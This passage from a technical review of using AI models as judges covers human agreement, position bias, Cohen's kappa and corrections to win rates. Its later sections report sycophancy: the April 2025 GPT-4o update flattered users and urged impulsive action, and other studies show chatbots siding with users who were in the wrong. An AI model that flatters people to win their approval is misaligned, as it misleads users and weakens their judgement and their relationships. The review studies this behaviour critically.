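The 66% and 85% figures come from the same judge and the same votes, but the 85% excludes the 36% of comparisons that GPT-4 or the person called a tie. The published counts imply that GPT-4 and the person gave the same verdict on only about a third of those excluded comparisons. So GPT-4 was good at matching people's clear preferences but poor at recognising when they had none. The same effect appears in *MindTailor*, a 2026 paper on emotional support, where three model judges agreed with each other on 66–76% of comparisons with ties included and 82–91% without.

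The comparison between GPT-4's 85% and the 81% between two people is uneven, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement between people is 33%. A judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about a similar mismatch. Its judges agreed with the majority of annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, but a majority vote is less noisy than a single person's vote.

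A better comparison is with the last row of the table, which Zheng and colleagues give as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4 was 5 points below this limit without ties and 15 points below with ties. The limit is probably too high, because the majority includes the vote of the person it is compared with, and the experiment collected little more than one vote per comparison on average.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4's judgment, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something the raters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

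Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, with two weaker judges as well:

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

With ties excluded, the three judges look almost equally good, and most of GPT-4's advantage doesn't show. GPT-3.5 and Claude score this well partly because they gave no consistent verdict on many of the harder comparisons, and the calculation leaves those comparisons out.

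### Agreement on closely matched models

Excluding ties, agreement also varied with the models GPT-4 was comparing, from about 70% when their win rates were similar to nearly 100% when they were very different. The lower end of this range matters most for comparing training methods, and it is close to GPT-4's agreement with people on DPO and PPO summaries in the DPO paper.

People also disagree more about close pairs, as they did in the DPO paper, so not every disagreement on these pairs is GPT-4's mistake. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, which gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about 11 points. Even a perfect judge could not reliably distinguish a true win rate of 55% from an even result.

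*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the closeness of a pair affects both how often a judge disagrees with people and how often it contradicts itself, problems that researchers usually treat separately. Many of the comparisons on which a judge is inconsistent matter little for ranking the models, so agreement and consistency are both poor guides to whether it will reproduce the human ranking. This fits Han and Kim's finding that judges with low agreement on single votes could still rank nine models well, but it gives little reassurance when the only two models of interest are close together.

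### Position bias and its remedies

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the same answer both times or call a tie both times.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
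| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The few remaining verdicts were in the wrong format. When the researchers swapped the labels, much of Claude's preference for the first answer moved to the second, so it was partly a preference for the label "Assistant A" rather than for the first position.

This was a deliberately hard test, since the same model had written both answers. With answers from different models, GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude, and on 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and the untuned LLaMA. Its consistency also varied by subject, from 86% of mathematics and coding questions to 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. Position bias was worst on open-ended requests, where researchers have the fewest alternatives to using a judge.

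The effect on a win rate depends on how the experimenter orders the answers. Suppose that a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of comparisons, and prefers model X in 60% of the others:

| Order | Win rate of model X |
|---|---|
| X always first | 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 72% |
| X always second | 0.6 × 70% = 42% |
| Random order, or both orders with conflicting verdicts as ties | 15% + 0.6 × 70% = 57% |

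If the judge always sees the two models' answers in the same order, position bias can make either model the winner. Randomising the order removes the advantage on average. Judging each pair in both orders removes it within each comparison, but requires twice as many judgments. With either remedy, X still has a smaller lead than the 60% it would have had without the bias. The main studies of PPO and DPO used one of these remedies, so position bias is unlikely to have favoured either method, but it probably made the differences between them harder to detect.

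Zheng and colleagues also added three examples of good judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same, and each judgment cost four times as much.

### Mathematics and reference answers

As a judge, GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. In one example, a customer buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. One of the two answers gave $295. GPT-4 calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked that answer correct. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers, it got $280.

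Zheng and colleagues tested two ways to stop GPT-4 accepting wrong answers to mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged answers to ten questions, seeing them in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before judging, it accepted a wrong answer in 6, sometimes because it copied an error from one of the answers into its own solution. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and the judging prompt included that solution as a reference. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the improvement is large and required no human solution.

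A reference can also mislead a judge. *AgentJudgeBench* tested six judges on 3,808 cases in which a model had to make a series of software tool calls, each depending on earlier ones. On the hardest cases, all six scored between 77% and 82% without a reference, regardless of size. Over the whole benchmark, showing the correct solution as a reference lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, probably because these judges relied on it too heavily. Detailed grading criteria raised scores by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and model, while asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

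### Twenty-one judges in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. It reused the human votes from MT-Bench and added JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness instead of preference. The JudgeBench questions cover mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis. The next table shows seven of the judges. The agreement figures exclude ties, and the last two columns show how often a judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

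| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 67.6% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
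| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1%, so the best did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. On JudgeBench, the scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%.

Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench is limited because people disagree with each other. If two people agree 81% of the time and their departures from the majority view are random, each gives that view about 89% of the time, by the same reasoning as for InstructGPT's labellers. A judge that always gave the majority view would therefore match about 89% of individual votes, close to the 90% that Zheng and colleagues measured for people. On JudgeBench, a perfect judge would score 100%, because the labels do not depend on anyone's taste.

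The limit explains why strong judges cannot score far above the others on MT-Bench, but not why weak judges do so well. That is probably because many of the comparisons are between very unequal models, and almost any judge gets those right. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it scored 66.4%, much closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

MT-Bench scores reflect little of the improvement in OpenAI's models as judges. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, agreement rose from 83.2% to 83.6% on MT-Bench and from 66.7% to 81.2% on JudgeBench. The versions of GPT-4 that judged the first DPO experiments are older than GPT-4o. They were not in Norman and colleagues' study, but they are unlikely to have been much better than GPT-4o at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their verdicts are therefore better evidence about which answers people liked than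 about which were right.

The scores may understate what the newer judges can do. Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted built-in reasoning in several of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test all the judges under similar conditions. They used a single prompt template, and all three benchmarks were in English. With 350 pairs, a JudgeBench score near 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

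### Order and length effects in newer judges

The strongest judges changed their verdicts on only 2–4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Weaker judges changed theirs much more often, especially on JudgeBench. Three of the judges in the table changed at least a quarter of their JudgeBench verdicts.

Repeating a judgment with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts across repeated runs on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it changed 19% of them when the answers swapped places.

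Norman and colleagues also give each judge a position bias score, which is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position. The scores range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, but they are hard to reconcile with the rates of changed verdicts. Without ties, a judge that changes its verdict on 19% of pairs can be at most 9.5 points from an even split, even if every change favours the same position. Qwen's score is twice that, and several other judges also exceed the limit. The scores must reflect something besides position, possibly ties, so the rates of changed verdicts are easier to interpret.

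Some newer judges favour the second answer rather than the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries on which a judge's verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. In both orders, it chose the summary shown second for 794 of them and the one shown first for only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary heavily, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so more mildly. All three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favoured the first answer. A fixed correction for position bias would therefore go wrong if a researcher switched to a judge with the opposite bias, whereas judging each pair in both orders works for either bias.

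Long answers can make position bias severe. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another. A judge choosing at random would do this 50% of the time. Treating these verdicts as ties would remove the bias but leave few usable comparisons.

Length seemed to matter less. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. They caution that this result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring the effect, and does not show that length bias has disappeared.

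### Cohen's kappa and the missing ties

Norman and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work is that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If both choose A half the time and B half the time, it is 0.5. Raw agreement of 85% then gives

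κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for all 21 judges. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had raw agreement of 84.8% and a kappa of 0.489. Norman and colleagues explain that chance agreement is about a third because MT-Bench has three verdicts (A, B and tie). They say raw agreement of 80–85% therefore corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

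The arithmetic does not support this. If chance agreement is a third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Chance agreement is less likely with three possible verdicts than with two, so the correction should be smaller.

Ties offer a better explanation. The appendix states that the raw agreement figures exclude them. It does not state whether kappa does, but the results make sense if kappa includes them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties, and 66% over three equally common verdicts gives

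κ = (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

This nearly equals Opus's kappa, so most of the gap would come from measuring raw agreement only on comparisons without ties, but kappa on all comparisons.

The other benchmarks support the same conclusion. Each pair in RewardBench, the third benchmark in the study, has one chosen and one rejected answer, so its labels contain no ties. Opus's raw agreement of 94.3% there should give a kappa of 0.89, and the reported value is 0.88. JudgeBench's labels also contain no ties, but a judge can still call one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 96.4% should give a kappa of 0.93, but the reported value is 0.84. Gemini would show this gap if it had called a tie on about 5% of the pairs, and those pairs counted in kappa but not in raw agreement. This would also explain how Opus could have a higher kappa than Gemini on JudgeBench despite its lower raw agreement.

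Norman and colleagues are still right to recommend reporting kappa and to warn that 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. But correcting for chance accounts for only about 15 of the 36 points between Opus's two figures. The rest probably comes from comparisons that one figure includes and the other leaves out. If so, the best judges of early 2026 agreed with people on about two thirds of MT-Bench comparisons when ties are included, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

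Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each verdict is. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, used a model to judge whether answers met each marking criterion. The model agreed with one human marker 89.5% of the time. If both verdicts had been equally common, kappa would have been 0.79, but it was 0.69, which implies that one verdict was much more common than the other. Kappas from different tasks are therefore only roughly comparable.

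### Specialist tasks

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary far more between tasks than MT-Bench alone would suggest:

| Task | What the judge decided | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling little-known facts | Which of three grades an answer deserved | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Avoiding undesirable behaviour in conversation | Whether a response broke a stated rule | 0.71 |
| Brazilian entrance exams | Whether an answer met a marking criterion | 0.64 to 0.69 |
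| Planning machine-learning research | How well a plan met expert guidelines | 0.30 |
| Replying to online hate speech | Which of two replies was better | 0.25 at most |

AI judges agreed with people most closely when they had something definite to check. Agreement was highest in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol graded four models on factual recall. It agreed with human graders on 90–93% of answers and ranked the models in the same order. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the study of undesirable behaviour, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well. The gap between judge–human and human–human agreement was wider for the entrance exams, where two human markers reached 0.82.

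The lowest figures come from *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which tested 144 combinations of judge, prompt and quality. The best kappa was 0.25 for coherence but 0.04 for whether a reply was suitable, barely better than chance. The judges were older open models, so the low agreement may be due more to the models than to the task.

Stronger judges have also shown low agreement with experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared its plan with one from the starting model. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus. Even so, the panel and the experts agreed that training had improved the plans, and the experts preferred the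 trained model's plans 70% of the time. The improvement was large enough for the panel to detect despite its errors on individual plans.

A judge's errors may not cancel out when there are more models to rank. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and model judges compare answers to doctors' questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but not on the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several judges did not help; the group's correlation was −0.07. The judges also reported larger differences between the tools than the specialists did, so a wide margin from a judge did not mean that experts would see one.

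Adding judges also doesn't help when they share a bias, as they did in the advertising benchmark *LLMAdBench*. Its raters compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, matched people's choices of A, B or tie on only 44–50% of comparisons. They changed an average of 31% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end.

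A judge's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another, so developers need to check it on the task they plan to use it for. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that automates part of this work by generating tests of situations in which a given judge and set of criteria might be unreliable.

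Developers can also train a judge on human votes from the task itself. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes. It agreed with new votes 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%, and 56.8% of the time when they were included. *LLMAdBench* used DPO to train Qwen3 8B on human choices about advertisements. Its agreement with people on unlabelled advertisements rose from 36.5% to 55.8%, higher than any of the eight larger judges.

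## When human ratings are a poor guide to helpfulness

Researchers usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, which assumes that people recognise the more helpful answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that users had liked in tests. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

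OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to excessive attention to short-term feedback. The company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which covers flattery and unwarranted agreement.

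OpenAI trained its ChatGPT models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

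An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a risky business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with 10% weight on approval | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total with 40% weight on approval | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight, and training then makes such answers more common. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward or results from removing one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

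The tests before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

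An AI judge that matched every user's choice would have supported the same decision. If, say, 55% of users in the A/B test preferred the new version, the judge would also have reported a 55% win rate, with raw agreement of 100% and a Cohen's kappa of 1. A judge that penalised flattery would have agreed with users less often and scored worse on both agreement measures, but it might have stopped the update.

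The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback therefore helped reveal a problem that earlier human reactions had helped hide. The A/B test had recorded whether a few people liked the model, but not in enough detail to show whether it was flattering them.

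OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, recruit volunteers for earlier testing and let users choose between several default personalities.

### Confident wording and missed errors

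Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because they miss its errors. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers did this when small models imitated ChatGPT's style, but those models differed from ChatGPT in ability as well as style. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the style in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

One group of crowd workers gave an overall score from 1 to 5 to each of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, which were written by four models or taken from the original datasets. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less, so a model could improve its score more by refusing less often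 than by getting its facts right.

For a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 answers and told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious in some of them. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 of the answers themselves for each kind of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in authoritative answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. These comparisons leave out refusals, which were much more common among the cautious answers.

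The raters were probably paying attention. To test this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt, and raters scored the irrelevant answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the irrelevant answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged details they had not checked.

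Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but better answers may also sound more confident, so this does not show that confident wording raised the scores. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. This is consistent with the concern that preference training rewards confidence, but the models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of that training. The researchers' own error checks may also contain mistakes.

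### How users rate flattery, and what it does to them

The clearest evidence on flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

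Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how flattery changed their average answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

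| Effect of flattery | Scenario, varied tone (804 people) | Scenario, varied source (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the messages they wrote to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering reply. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or honest, so many did not recognise the flattery.

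The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after one interaction, not what they later did. They also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Reddit users had already judged the person in the scenarios to be in the wrong, but the live conflicts had no such verdict. The live experiment therefore shows that flattery changed people's view of who was right, but not that it made their view less accurate.

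Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The default version had no special instructions, two called for different degrees of flattery, and an "objective" version put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. On TruthfulQA, after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was still correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

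Each of 200 people then discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in separate tests.

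In a second study, 198 people each revised two emails with feedback from one version. An AI grader's scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, and the confidence intervals rule out an average difference from the default much larger than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The objective version's bluntness therefore had no clear benefit on this task, though the task may have been too easy to show one.

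Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and people may have disliked only the tone. Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone did not significantly change how people rated the quality of advice. This makes tone a less likely explanation, although the advice in their study concerned personal conflicts.

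Other studies suggest that the effects depend on what researchers measure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included the neutral AI that the Reddit-based experiments lacked, and reports that flattery made contact with other people less rewarding over time. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot tended to flatter users in all 30 decision tasks. Yet after people used it, their beliefs about what others would choose became slightly less extreme, by 0.11 standard deviations.

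### Why people disagree, and what a majority vote hides

Two people may choose different answers because one was careless, one lacked the knowledge to spot an error, or they wanted different things. People agreed 81% of the time on MT-Bench, and the remaining disagreements combine all three causes. The usual remedy is to take a majority vote among several raters, but how well this works depends on the cause of the disagreement.

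In the next table, the careless raters each choose the correct answer 70% of the time. The raters without expertise choose it only 40% of the time, because the wrong answer sounds more confident. In the last row, neither answer is wrong, and 60% of people prefer the shorter one. The table assumes that raters vote independently.

| Chance that the majority chooses | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 101 raters |
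|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, with careless raters | 70% | 78% | 84% | Over 99% |
| The correct answer, with raters who lack expertise | 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| The shorter answer, when tastes differ | 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |

Taking a majority vote among more raters corrects careless mistakes, but it also makes an error that most raters share more likely to determine the label. When tastes differ, more votes reliably identify the more popular answer, but the majority label omits how many people preferred the other one. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model trained on majority labels would learn to give everyone short answers. Keeping the vote counts would preserve the split, though the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether it came from taste or from error.

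One way to separate these causes is to ask raters about specific qualities as well as their overall choice. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did this with 21 model judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. They distinguish perception, such as seeing that one answer is more detailed, from prioritisation, which is how much that detail matters to the choice. Their formula for a judge's choice is

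P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁·d₁ + w₂·d₂ + …)

Each d records which answer has more of a quality, each w is the weight the judge gives that quality, and b is a constant. Suppose A is more specific (d₁ = 1), B is more concise (d₂ = −1) and b is zero. A judge with weights of 1.5 for specificity and 0.5 for concision prefers A with probability σ(1) ≈ 73%. A judge with the weights reversed prefers A with probability 27%, although both judges see the same differences between the answers.

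In a small version of the study, seven people judged 21 pairs that the researchers had selected because model judges disagreed about them. The people agreed with one another on 57.6% of overall choices but 92.8% of judgments about specific qualities, which suggests that they mostly saw the same differences and weighed them differently. Because of how the pairs were chosen, the figures do not show how often people's disagreements in general come from different priorities.

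Model judges also sometimes assess the same quality differently. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2%. Disagreements about facts call for better checking, but raters can have different priorities without any of them being wrong.

Cao and colleagues also adjusted a judge's weights to fit a chosen set of labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs. Someone still has to choose whose labels to use, and the datasets conflict. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another.

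### When one rater accepts both verdicts

A single person may also find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It often arises because the instructions leave a word such as "helpful" open to several readings. Forcing raters to pick one verdict hides it. Here are two invented answers, each rated by 100 people:

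| | Only "helpful" is reasonable | Only "unhelpful" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced votes for "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Answer 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

If the people who would accept either verdict split evenly when forced to choose, both answers get 60 votes for "helpful" and 40 for "unhelpful". A judge that calls either answer unhelpful therefore matches only 40 of the forced votes. But 80 people would accept that verdict for answer 2, and only 40 would accept it for answer 1. Collecting more forced votes would not reveal this difference.

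Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices, where people had to pick a single verdict, could lead to performance up to 31% worse than selecting one using all the verdicts people found reasonable. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge of toxic language ranked second worst when the researchers used forced choices.

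The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers used a range of assumptions to estimate which other verdicts people would accept. The size of the effect depends on those assumptions. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and did not include choosing between a PPO and a DPO answer. Still, their main recommendation, to give raters a tie option with clear instructions on when to use it, applies to that choice too. Where that isn't possible, they recommend letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable.

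### The case for keeping human preference as the standard

For many requests, how helpful an answer is depends partly on what the person wants. No outside test can settle how much detail a travel plan needs or whether a grieving person wants advice. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam has a good reason to prefer it to a list of their weaknesses. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts about ChatGPT, found that some users considered the chatbot's constant approval meaningless, while others valued it as emotional support.

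The standards that critics use also come from people. Hosking and colleagues relied on their own error checks. Cheng and colleagues relied on the opinions of Reddit users, and acknowledge in a 2025 preprint of their study that ideal behaviour varies between people, contexts and cultures. OpenAI's employees wrote the rules that discourage sycophancy in its models. Replacing users' ratings with experts' can correct factual mistakes, but on questions of taste it may only replace one group's preferences with another's.

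This is a strong argument for asking people, but a weaker one for relying on their first reaction. A user who likes an answer may reject it after learning that it contains a false claim, or regret following its advice a month later. Those later judgments are also human preferences, and they are better informed. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows this reasoning, but such satisfaction is hard to measure. Continued use is a poor measure of it, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering model.

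Letting users choose a personality would help where people want different things. OpenAI accepted that one default could not suit everyone, given that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the update. But choosing a personality doesn't help a user notice a factual error stated confidently, so accuracy still needs a separate check.

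## Using a small human sample to correct a judge's win rate

An AI judge can get the win rate wrong when people's preferences are the right standard. In the human study of DPO's summaries, people preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time, but GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose DPO only 47% of the time. A researcher can estimate and correct for such an error with a modest number of human verdicts.

### How a judge's errors enter the win rate

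Let p be the share of comparisons in which people prefer method A. Let a be the judge's accuracy when people prefer A, and b its accuracy when they prefer B. The judge picks A when people prefer A and it is right, and also when people prefer B and it is wrong:

judge's win rate for A = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The DPO study did not report a and b, but they follow from three published figures if all three describe the same summaries. With DPO as method A, p is 0.58, the judge's win rate is 0.47 and raw agreement is 0.70. Agreement equals p·a + (1 − p)·b, so adding it to the judge's win rate cancels b:

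0.47 + 0.70 = 2 · 0.58 · a + 0.42

This gives a ≈ 0.65 and b ≈ 0.77. GPT-4 matched the human choice more often when people preferred PPO than when they preferred DPO, and the difference was enough to reverse the result. At these accuracies, people would have had to prefer DPO more than 65% of the time for GPT-4 to put it ahead.

If the accuracies a and b are equal and above 50%, the judge's errors act like the random errors in AlpacaFarm, which move a win rate towards 50% without reversing it. With both at 70%, a human win rate of 58% becomes a judge win rate of 53%. GPT-4 with the concise prompt came close to this case, since the same calculation gives accuracies of 68% and 65%.

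### Inverting the formula

Solving for p gives a corrected win rate:

p = (judge's win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the DPO study, this is (0.47 + 0.774 − 1) / (0.647 + 0.774 − 1) = 0.58. The match with the human figure is not evidence that the correction works, because a and b came from that figure. The correction is useful when a researcher estimates a and b on a small human-labelled sample and applies them to many more comparisons that only the judge has rated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

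Suppose that a judge compares answers to 2,000 prompts and people label a random 200 of them. These invented counts resemble the DPO study:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 72 | 40 | 112 |
| People pick B | 20 | 68 | 88 |

The estimated accuracies are 72/112 = 64% for a and 68/88 = 77% for b. If the judge picks A on 47% of the other 1,800 prompts, the corrected win rate is 58%. Its uncertainty has three sources, which Lee and colleagues combine as follows:

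variance = [ w(1 − w)/n + p²·a(1 − a)/m_A + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m_B ] / (a + b − 1)²

Here w is the judge's win rate on n unlabelled prompts, and m_A and m_B are the numbers of labelled prompts on which people preferred A and B. Collecting more judge verdicts reduces only the first term. Dividing by (a + b − 1)² multiplies the whole variance by almost 6 in this example, so the 95% margin of error is about 16 points. The researcher would have done better to use the 200 human labels alone, which give 56% with a margin of 7 points.

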